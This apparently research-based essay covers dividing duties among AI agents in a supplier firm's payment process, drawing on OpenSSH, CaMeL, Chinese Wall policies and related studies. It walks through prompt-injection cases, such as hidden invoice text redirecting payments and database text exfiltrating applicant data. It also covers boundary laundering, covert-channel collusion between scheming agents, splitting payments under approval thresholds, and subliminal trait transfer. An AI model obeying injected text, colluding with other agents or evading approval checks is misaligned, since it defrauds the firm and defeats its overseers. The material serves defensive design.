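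The developers are still refining the division more than twenty years later. OpenSSH's *Splitting sshd* sets the goal of putting all the privileged code in a separate program from the unprivileged code. OpenSSH's *release 10.0* (2025) moved the login code into its own program, so that it shares no memory with the code that handles the rest of the connection. OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) tightened the checks on data passing between the parts. It also made the server stop if it can't turn on its Linux sandbox, whereas earlier versions logged the error and continued. A firm that divides work among agents also needs to decide whether its system should stop or continue when a safeguard fails to start.

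The comparison with AI agents is limited because the monitor handles only a short list of requests, and most have a definite right answer. For example, a password is either correct or not. An agent with shell access can propose an almost unlimited variety of commands, and whether one is acceptable often depends on the agent's reason for running it.

### A test of the four roles with an AI agent

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, by the independent researcher Qishuai Jing, measured how well this separation works for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate, which is an ordinary program with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person to approve it. An executor checks the approval again before running the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

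Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the gate, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults in the system itself. The main comparison covers five of the system's eight variants. Attack success is the share of attempts to get past the gate that the system permitted, based on 117 of the 122 because the other five could never have run.

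| Variant | Attack success | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with direct access | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design with four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a check of file contents before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The four roles and their rules still let through 30.8% of the attacks. Adding the sandbox cuts this to 7.7%, because it also blocks commands that the gate has allowed. A firm that copied the roles but left out the sandbox would get much less protection than the headline figure suggests.

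Checking file contents before execution did not affect attack success because the check instead addresses content that changes after approval. Jing's first version had tied each approval to a description of the action rather than the bytes that would run. With the check added, the system blocked 90.3% of changes made after approval, up from 61.3%. Making approvals single-use raised the share of blocked reuse attempts from 77.8% to 100%. Jing found both flaws by running the tests, after design reviews had missed them.

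Six of the 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%) failed, though the gate blocked none of them. They failed because the sandbox blocked work in some folders where the gate allowed it, so a firm could probably reduce these failures by giving both the same boundaries.

The auditor's log lost records when more than one process wrote to it at the same time. With two processes, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. In the supplier firm, an auditor would have trouble matching bank statements to approvals if nearly a third of the approvals were missing from the log.

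Jing also tested three AI models without a gate, telling them to seek approval before any dangerous action. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. This figure probably exaggerates how often they ignored the instruction, because the study's headline results count a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request. Counted the same way, the gate's sandboxed variant wrongly allowed 23.0% of operations. That is a better comparison for the 78.1% than the 7.7% is, although the models faced a smaller sample of cases. When Jing gave a model the same case five times, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

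The study has one author, used one computer and covers one operating system. The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing reran some of the attacks against the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 that properly tested it took effect. That is 7.6%, but these were not the five attacks the simulation had predicted, so the close match is partly luck. A more convincing result comes from 88 attacks Jing ran with the real sandbox on and again with it off. Turning it off let through 45 attacks that it had stopped, and no attack took effect only with the sandbox on.

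Jing assumed that the agent can't alter the gate, its rules or the log, and didn't study collusion between agents. The results are therefore evidence about one hijacked or misbehaving agent facing a fixed program. They don't cover what would happen if the supplier firm's preparer and approver worked together.

### Write, gate and execute in L3M

*L3M*, a system from Amazon researchers, can use separate agents to build a program and run it, with a gate between them. The gate approves the program's exact bytes by recording their digest, and the agent that runs the program can write only to a fresh output folder.

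In the simplest case, an agent edits a Makefile, a file of instructions for building a program, and only a person can approve it. The digest covers the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. Any edit to these cancels the approval, and the AI model can't add instructions when the build runs. Unlike Jing's approvals, this one can be reused any number of times while the files stay the same. That is reasonable for a build, which can usually run again without harm, but it would be a bad rule for payments.

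Building a program can run code that the writing agent supplied. L3M therefore has to confine the build step in its own sandbox, even though a different agent runs the finished program.

L3M also uses an AI reviewer with no tools. By default, it reviews any call whose effects the system can neither undo nor limit in advance. The call goes ahead only if the reviewer judges it safe and the agent still proposes it, or if the two can't agree and a person approves. A computer-checked proof establishes that such calls always go to review, but there is no proof that the reviewer judges them correctly. The researchers describe review as "defence in depth, not a boundary", and regard the permissions that the software enforces as the boundary.

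The test used 37 programming tasks, with three attempts at each. The agent's success rate was 41.7% with a shell and no review. It fell by about a third, to 27.0%, when the agent had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or limit in advance. Adding the reviewer to the version with a shell barely changed the success rate but increased the number of model calls by roughly 85%. The test contained no attacks, so it doesn't show how much safety the tool limits or the reviewer added.

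### What rules can settle and what takes judgement

The payment sequence combines both kinds of protection, and they cover different questions.

| Step | A program with fixed rules can check | Somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Is the account on the supplier list? | Is the invoice for something the firm needs? |
| Approve | Does the amount match the order? | Is there a good reason for an unusual price? |
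| Execute | Does the transfer match an unused approval? | – |
| Audit | Does every transfer have an approval? | Does a series of valid payments look suspicious? |

The fixed checks give the same result whether the agent making the request is careless, compromised or scheming, but they depend heavily on correct information. In one test by Xu and colleagues, the software handled all 9,584 cases safely when its description of each tool was accurate. When the researchers labelled tools that change things as read-only, 97.1% of the cases became unsafe. The agents must therefore have no influence over these labels, just as none of the supplier firm's agents can edit the supplier list.

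AI judgement can be quite good when the model has the relevant facts. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, then altered one of these partway through the task. When the models weren't told of the alteration, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authorisation in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When they were told, the counts fell to one and zero. Two smaller models improved less, and one of them still went ahead in 15 runs. But an approval can also lapse after the model's last check, so even if the model always obeys the rule, a program needs to check that the approval still holds at the moment of execution.

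The approver's judgement remains the weak point. Text from an outsider may mislead the approver, or the approver may share the preparer's faults. If the approver accepts a false invoice, the digest will match, the approval will not have been used before, and the payment program will send the money, because it checks only that the firm pays what the approver approved.

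## What passes from one role to another

An outsider's text can mislead the approver only if another role passes it on. The supplier firm can't block all communication between its agents, because the preparer needs the reader's form and the approver needs the preparer's draft. But it can limit what the messages contain and what the receiving agent can do in response. Good defences now exist against hidden instructions that an honest agent forwards by mistake, but defences against agents that deliberately signal to each other are much weaker, partly for a reason computer scientists have known since the 1970s.

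### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into programs, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own folder, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging notes. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

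According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company but couldn't specify which it was using. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would have its own capability for the statistics file. The customer would have to supply one for the debugging notes, and couldn't supply one for the billing file without already having it.

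An AI agent that reads a firm's mail and pays its bills is in the compiler's position, because it has the firm's authority and handles text from strangers. It is worse off in one respect, because the compiler received the file name as a separate input, whereas a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a model obey one part of that stream and treat the rest only as material. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal definition of a system free of such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted data not influence trusted actions. The main defences for AI agents try to enforce a similar rule.

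### Keeping the reader away from the tools

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it never sees text from outside. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, and the designer assumes it could go rogue at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and carries results between the models.

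If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to summarize VAR1. The controller gets the summary from the quarantined model, stores it as VAR2, and displays it when the privileged model instructs it to. The privileged model handles only the labels. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

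Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake can let outside text through. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes another flaw. In its example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and hidden text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

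Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. The software that runs this program tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and anything computed from a tagged value inherits the tags. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the tags against a policy. A policy might allow emails to trusted addresses but require the user's approval for any others. Bob's false address would carry a tag showing that it came from the notes, so the assistant couldn't use it without that approval.

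### One invoice, step by step

Suppose the supplier firm rebuilds its preparer in this way. An employee tells the preparer to pay any of today's invoices that match the firm's records. Before any agent opens an invoice, the preparer writes this plan:

1. Take the next invoice from the mailbox.
2. Ask the reader for the supplier, order number, amount and bank account.
3. Look up the order, the delivery record and the supplier's account on the supplier list.
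4. If everything matches, draft a payment to the account on the list. Otherwise, send the invoice to a person.

The invoice for forty chairs arrives with hidden white text instructing any AI to use a new bank account and to inform its colleagues that the supplier has changed banks. The reader obeys, returning the attacker's account number and adding a sentence about the new bank to the supplier's name. The software tags both values as coming from the invoice. The preparer has already written its plan and sees neither value, so the sentence can't influence it. The software finds no supplier with that name and sends the invoice to a person.

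The tags protect the firm even if the preparer writes a careless plan. If the policy requires every payment's account to come from the supplier list, a plan that copies the account from the form will fail at the step that drafts the payment.

The attacker can still influence which branch of the plan the software follows. A false order number might send a good invoice to a person, which wastes time, or make the firm pay a genuine supplier for a different order that has also arrived. Control-flow integrity is the property that an agent's actions stay within a plan determined only by trusted information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes influence over branches from a violation of this property, since outside data may select an existing branch but can't add a new one.

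This invoice is easy to handle because the firm can compare it with its own records. If a user asks an agent to read a file and pay whatever it requests, the file is the only source for the account number. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that in the only two successful attacks on their agent, the attacker had replaced such a file with a false payment request. Tracking the source of the data can't distinguish a false request from a real one in the same place. The software could refuse to pay from any file, but then it couldn't do the task. The firm would have the same problem with a new supplier, whose account isn't on its list yet, so a person has to confirm the account another way.

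These designs are weaker against false data than against hidden instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL only reduced the success rate of attacks that used false data from 49.1% to 25.0%, or to 23.1% with data tracking.

### When agents forward each other's text

CaMeL's designers had a single agent in mind. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a system of several agents, each protected by CaMeL, is still safe. They built one with an orchestrator and two other agents, one that reads a database and one that sends messages. The user asked it to message Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service, with a summary of all job applicants. The researchers had put an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

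The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, because neither planning model saw the database's contents. But the orchestrator's plan was to include the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the hidden text and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for untrusted data becoming trusted by moving from one agent to another.

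They also proved that this problem can arise in any system where agents call other agents, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result in a request to another. In every such system, some user request lets the untrusted data determine an agent's plan. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends treating one agent's message as a limited contribution and never as a command that others obey without checking.

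Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every request into a message and variables. The message contains instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The variables contain data, which that model can refer to by name but can't read. The software rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. In the supplier firm, the preparer could send the approver the fixed message "check this draft against the records" and put the draft in a variable. If the preparer pasted the supplier's description of the chairs into the message, the software would reject the message.

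### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office, a bank account, a Slack workspace and a travel agency. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it by dividing each setting's tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. For banking, one agent handles payments, another reads files and a third manages the account. Without attacks or CaMeL, five models completed an average of 71.7% of the tasks with the tools divided, about the same as the 71.0% they completed when one agent had all the tools. However, the tools were grouped by subject, and a division designed to limit harm might be less convenient.

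They then ran 949 combinations of task and attack with each model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

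Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents did so through boundary laundering. The two newest models resisted almost every attack without an added defense, but this may reflect the benchmark's use of fixed attacks more than the models' robustness. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks, tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter that looks for malicious text. None of the fixed attacks succeeded, but 8.2% of the generated ones did. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

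CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. For example, if a delivery record showed that part of an order had moved to a second invoice, an ordinary agent could look up that invoice, but an agent with a fixed plan could do so only if the plan had allowed for it.

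Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on where data may go. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, compared it with their own agent, Randori, and found that adding such policies can reduce performance. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, had a similar loss across all four settings.

| System | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
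|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies (banking) | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies (banking) | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori (banking) | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| SPA without data-flow checks (all settings) | 53.0% | 4 of 949 |
| SPA with data-flow checks (all settings) | 29.0% | 0 of 949 |

The banking results in the table all use GPT-5.2. They come from 16 tasks with three attempts at each, so the usefulness figures are imprecise, but the fall from 66.7% to 37.5% is large. In SPA, about 53% of the runs stopped because a check blocked outside data from entering a sensitive tool.

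The policies might seem to add very little security given their drawbacks, partly because many of the attacks are easy to stop. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking combinations, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, a plan to summarise recent transactions contains no step that sends money. Writing the plan first generally defeats these attacks without any tags. Policies matter more in the other 47, where the plan already includes an action the attacker could use, as it does when the task is to pay an invoice.

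Randori did better because its planning model can mark particular outside data as acceptable for a particular use, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Without endorsement, Randori completed 30 of 48 tasks instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another. Some other designs also avoid the trade-off. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that its data-flow controls raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7% and lowered attack success by 23.7%, compared with no defence. With one model, though, the policies blocked some safe actions.

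### Why these designs need a planner they can trust

All of these designs assume that the planning model tries to do what the user asked. Control-flow integrity guarantees that the agent follows the plan, even if the plan is bad. If the supplier firm's preparer is scheming, it can write a plan that pays a false invoice, and the software will protect that plan from outside interference as it would any other. The designs therefore protect much less against a scheming planner than against a compromised reader.

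Endorsement has the same weakness. Randori's planner decides what to endorse before it sees any outside text, so instructions hidden in that text can't influence the decision. But a scheming planner could endorse the attacker's account number on its own.

Limits that the planner can't waive, such as the payment program's fixed checks, still work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test of such limits in which the researchers insert the attacker's chosen action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The result then can't depend on the model's judgment.

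*L3M* applies the same principle when its agents run programs. Text that an agent reads can change what the agent requests but not what it has permission to do. L3M also separates reading private data from sending anything out. If a step opens private source code, neither that step nor any later step in the same plan has a network connection. This rule applies regardless of the planner's motives, so it would also stop an honest agent that needed to read a private file and then email a customer about it.

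The supplier firm's approver is a further defence, but if it is also scheming, the two agents might coordinate through their work messages.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells the example Butler Lampson used in 1973 to describe the basic difficulty. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which has to send its owner a bill but must not reveal the data. The program could hide some of the data in the amount of the bill, which the owner receives legitimately. This is a covert channel, a path that carries information it was not designed to carry.

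One remedy is to have the customer calculate the bill and let the owner accept or reject it, so that the service program no longer chooses the amount. Similarly, the supplier firm's software can take the amount from the purchase order and use the reader's form only to check for a match. The preparer then learns whether the amounts match but never sees a number the reader chose. Lampson doubted that anyone could find and remove every such channel in even a moderately complicated system. If designers can't remove a channel, they can still reduce how much information it can carry.

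In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer strictly defined what it would mean to remove every channel. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can observe. Full noninterference between the reader and the preparer would make the form useless, because the preparer has to see some difference between a good invoice and a bad one. Designers therefore apply the requirement only to particular flows, requiring, for example, that secret data not affect anything an outsider can see.

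Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof of a version of noninterference for every program in their language, including agents that write and run their own code. Their version compares probabilities, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and it ignores what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues showed that its tags can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step. Their theorem doesn't cover flows that the program deliberately endorses. Roles that work together will always have some permitted flows, so it matters how much information those flows can carry.

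### What a narrower message costs

The capacity of a message depends on how many different messages the sender could choose:

capacity in bits = log₂(number of possible messages)

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most 1 bit. A choice among 20 options carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A note of 200 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, could carry up to 200 × log₂ 27, or about 950 bits. A note that has to read like normal English carries less, but still far more than 4.3 bits.

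Suppose the warehouse received only 38 of the 40 chairs, so the approver rejects the payment. The table compares three ways the approver could reply to the preparer, assuming the firm handles 300 invoices a month.

| Reply | Capacity | Capacity per month | What the preparer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 300 bits | Something is wrong with the draft |
| One of 20 fixed replies | 4.3 bits | About 1,300 bits | The quantity doesn't match the delivery |
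| Note of 200 characters | Up to 950 bits | Up to 285,000 bits | 38 chairs arrived, so pay for 38 now and the rest later |

If the approver can only reply "no", the preparer has to repeat every check or pass the case to a person. If the approver can send a fixed code that points to the delivery record, the preparer can look there and find the number 38 for itself. Replacing notes with codes therefore loses little useful information if both agents can read the same records. It loses much more if the approver knows something the preparer can't look up, such as an explanation that the warehouse gave by phone. For those cases, the firm could make the twentieth code "ask a person" and let the approver write a full note that only the person sees.

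Willison describes a published design in which separate agents each read one file and return a single bit indicating whether it is relevant. The system then collects the relevant files. Short fixed answers also leave no room for a hidden instruction. Multi-CaMeL doesn't need them for that purpose because its planning model never reads the variables, which can therefore contain pages of text. A firm that worries only about outsiders can thus allow much longer messages than one that also worries about scheming agents.

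An approver that uses "yes" and "no" to signal something else will sometimes have to reject a good payment or accept a bad one, which the auditor may notice. Signalling through a free-text note may avoid this risk, because the verdict can stay correct. If the approver honestly accepts 95% of drafts, each verdict carries an average of only about 0.29 bits of real information, so even a one-bit channel has some spare capacity.

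These figures cover only the intended message. Anything else the sender can vary and the receiver can observe, such as the time of the reply, adds capacity. The firm may also overlook a channel. The evaluator METR found, for example, that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation communicated with each other in July 2026.

### Why a small channel can still do great harm

Under Lampson's fallback, the most information that can leak is the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages. Schroeder de Witt argues that this doesn't limit the harm when the sender can choose what to reveal. An ordinary faulty program might leak an arbitrary fragment of a customer's file, but a capable agent could use one bit to answer the most damaging yes-or-no question about the customer, such as whether they are likely to default on a loan. In the supplier firm, an agent could use one bit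 to tell an accomplice whether a person will review a payment.

The receiver has to know which question the bit answers. Schroeder de Witt thinks agents with similar knowledge could often work this out without discussing it, because the same question would seem most important to both. This seems especially plausible for copies of one model, but his paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often it would happen.

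He says a limit on leakage meaningfully limits harm if any one of three conditions holds: the sender doesn't choose strategically what to send, the agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful question, or the channel carries less information than the answer would require. The last condition is often easy to meet for a large secret, such as a database of a million customers, but for a yes-or-no secret it requires closing the channel almost completely.

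Schroeder de Witt accepts that better AI also helps monitors detect more signals, but he expects the agents to gain more. His reason is that monitors mostly get better at finding and narrowing channels, while agents get better at using whatever capacity is left. He offers no measurements for this, and the outcome could be different in a system with very few channels.

His practical advice doesn't depend on that prediction. Since some communication will remain, designers should limit what the agents could achieve if they coordinated. For the supplier firm, that means asking what is the worst the preparer and the approver could do together. If the payment program accepts only accounts on the supplier list and caps each month's total, they can't get past either limit by signaling to each other.

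### Subliminal learning

Influence can also pass between agents through training, even if neither agent intends it. In a paper in *Nature*, Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. Their experiments start with a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then train a "student" model on the remaining sequences and ask it for its favourite animal.

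Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in experiments by Cloud and colleagues, student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

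Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, preserving only the frequency of each number. Students still acquired 40–92% of the original preference in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in larger OLMo models. No single sequence contained the preference, so nobody could have found it by reading the sequences individually.

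Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it usually disappeared if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the instructions it had trained with, but in only 0.9% when the instructions gave it a different name. The team also concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that the effect depends on LoRA. In their tests, 87% of answers named the teacher's favourite after training the smallest possible add-on, compared with 3% after training all the weights. But other ways of restricting the training also strengthened the effect, and so did more data. Tang and colleagues produced the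 effect in a small model while training all the weights.

The effect is much stronger if the teacher and student come from the same base model, which is the model developers train further to make more specialised versions. Among students that acquired more of the preference than any student in a comparison group, Tang and colleagues found a median gain of 35.3 percentage points for Pythia students that started from the same model as their teacher. The median was 6.0 points if the two models started with the same random weights but were originally trained on the same data in a different order, and 0.8 points if both the weights and the order differed. There were exceptions, including one gain of 61.1 points in the last group. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

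Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters after training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions, though it remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as a comparison student's 9.3%.

The supplier firm's agents wouldn't affect each other like this just by exchanging forms, because reading a form doesn't change a model's weights. The risk arises if the firm trains its approver on the preparer's past drafts, perhaps to reduce unnecessary rejections. Even if the drafts contained only correct amounts and order numbers and passed every content check, they could still move the approver towards the preparer's hidden tendencies. More drafts could make this worse. Using a different base model for the approver would probably remove most of the effect, and training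 neither agent on the other's work would avoid it altogether.

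## Cutting one task into parts

Processing a payment is easy to divide because accountants worked out the steps long ago. Other jobs that a firm might give AI agents, such as choosing a new supplier or investigating a complaint, have no standard steps, so somebody has to decide where to divide them. Smaller parts leave each agent with less to misuse, but they also make it harder for any agent to see what the whole job is for and give more influence to whoever divides the work.

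### When harmless parts add up to harm

A collection of facts can be more sensitive than any single fact in it. Database researchers call this the aggregation problem. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues survey it in *NCSC Technical Report 005*, written for the US National Computer Security Center. One of their examples is an intelligence agency's telephone book. Each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified, perhaps because it reveals the agency's size or its staff's skills. Similarly, knowing that one circuit in a network has failed is harmless, but an attacker with a list of every failed circuit may be able to work out which remaining link to cut.

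Some combinations are fairly easy to guard. An employee's name and a salary figure may both be unclassified while the link between them is sensitive, and a database designer can restrict access to that link. The telephone book is harder because only a large enough collection of entries needs protection, and it is difficult to say how many entries are too many. According to Ashby and colleagues, effective ways to enforce such limits still needed research, and some researchers considered the limits unsound in principle. In *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (1994), Motro, Marks and Jajodia proposed starting from the specific secrets in a database and limiting how much of each is disclosed.

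Actions can add up in the same way. Suppose a firm has three maintenance agents. One moves old payment logs to an archive to save space. Another cancels the backup because the archive now holds the same files. A month later, the third deletes the archive because nobody has opened it. Each agent has a sensible reason and the necessary permission, but together they destroy the evidence an auditor would need. People have also deliberately split harmful projects into requests that looked innocent individually, and AI models answered them.

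### Deciding access by what a participant has already seen

Limits on individual roles can't prevent this kind of harm, because every role stays within its limits. The system also has to keep track of what has already happened. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash described a way to do this for information. They based it on a rule from British finance that a market analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitors.

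Their model groups files by company, and groups competing companies into a "conflict of interest class". A new analyst may open any company's files. Once she has opened Oil Company A's files, she can still open Bank A's, but the system blocks her from opening Oil Company B's. The software keeps a table of who has opened what, so her permissions depend on her own history. Everyone may read data disguised well enough to hide which company it describes.

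Fixed permissions can't fully reproduce this. If an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over her files, the system needs a record of whether the colleague has already read a competitor's files. Nash's later proposal with Poland also relies on a history, because it labels each invoice with the people who have handled it.

The rule determines how many people a firm needs. If one class contains five car makers, the firm needs at least five analysts to cover them all. Even five may not be enough, because if each covers a different car maker but all five also choose Oil Company A, none of them can open Oil Company B's files.

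Information can also get around the wall indirectly. Suppose one analyst covers Oil Company A and Bank A, and another covers Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies a note about Oil Company A into Bank A's files, the second can read it, although neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore proposed that anyone able to read one company's confidential data should be barred from writing to another company's files. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) found this very restrictive, since a user could write to only one place and only early on. He proposed letting the set of conflicts change over time, with extra walls to block indirect leaks. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) argue that the original paper also left its rules for writing to files open to several readings, and they worked out a precise version with machine-checked proofs.

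AI agents make the staffing problem much easier. A human analyst who has read Oil Company A's plans can't forget them, but a firm can start a new copy of an agent for each company at almost no cost. As long as the copies don't share a memory, a new copy won't have read any other company's plans.

It is less clear who should count as one participant. Brewer and Nash applied their rule to the human user rather than to each program the user runs, because otherwise a user could open both oil companies' files through two programs. An orchestrator that sends one agent to each company's files and reads both answers gets around the rule in the same way, so its history needs to include everything its agents have told it.

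Some recent designs for AI agents track information in this way. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, a framework from January 2026, records flows between agents, tools and databases as a graph and applies a rule whenever a path through the graph matches a listed pattern. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) traces the Chinese Wall's place in the history of access control and argues that research on agents has not yet fully absorbed the related idea of judging data by its history as well as its label. These methods still depend on someone listing the dangerous combinations in advance. A rule that at least one copy of the payment logs must always exist would have stopped the three maintenance agents, but the firm would have had to think of it beforehand.

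### What the approver must see to catch a false supplier

An agent with a narrow view may be unable to tell an honest task from a dishonest one, however intelligent it is. Suppose a dishonest manager at the supplier firm invents a company, Hollis Office Services, and persuades the colleague who keeps the supplier list to add it. Each month, Hollis sends an invoice for $4,800 for "workspace assessments". The manager enters a matching purchase order and records the work as done.

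The approver receives a draft whose bank account matches the supplier list and whose amount matches the order. According to the delivery record, the firm received the service. On this evidence, approving the payment is the right decision. To find the fraud, the approver would need answers that aren't in its records, and getting each one would require more access.

| Question | Access required | Risk this adds | Narrower alternative |
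|---|---|---|---|
| Is Hollis a real business? | The public company register, through the internet | Web pages may contain injected instructions, and the agent can send data out | A program looks up the registration number and returns fixed fields |
| Does an employee own the account? | Payroll records | The agent can read everyone's salary and bank details | A program compares the account numbers and returns yes or no |
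| Did the assessments happen? | Staff email and calendars | The agent can read private messages and outsiders' text | A second employee confirms the work on a form |
| Do the payments look odd as a series? | The full payment history | The agent can read all of the firm's spending | A program returns the supplier's start date, number of payments and total |

With all the access in the second column, the approver could read much of the firm's confidential data and send it anywhere on the internet. An attacker would gain more by taking over the approver than any other agent in the system. The alternatives in the last column avoid most of this risk. The payroll check, for example, gives the approver only one bit of information per supplier.

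However, each program checks only for what its designer thought of. If the manager uses a cousin's bank account, the payroll check finds nothing. An investigator free to look around might notice that Hollis's first invoice arrived a week after the manager joined, or that nobody in the offices Hollis supposedly assessed has heard of the company.

The firm can reduce the danger by giving this broader view to an agent that has no part in making payments. The auditor already reads invoices, logs and bank statements and can't change anything. If it also gets the payroll and email records, an attacker who takes it over can learn a great deal but still can't move money. The firm would need to cut the auditor off from the internet and restrict what it can put in its reports. But the auditor checks payments only after they're made, so if it takes three months to notice the pattern, the firm will have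 lost $14,400. To prevent that, the firm could hold the first payment to every new supplier until a person with wider access has checked that the business exists.

### Who makes the cuts and assembles the results

The participant that divides a task decides what each agent sees, and often also assembles the results and decides which of them count. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes an orchestrator that decides how to combine the agents' outputs, whether it can override their decisions, whether memory persists between rounds, and when to stop.

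With these powers, an orchestrator can steer an outcome without any access to the bank. It could send the same question to three agents and keep the answer it prefers. It could leave out the delivery note showing that only 38 of 40 chairs arrived. If payments above 10,000 dollars need a person's approval, it could split a 12,000-dollar purchase into three orders of 4,000 dollars each.

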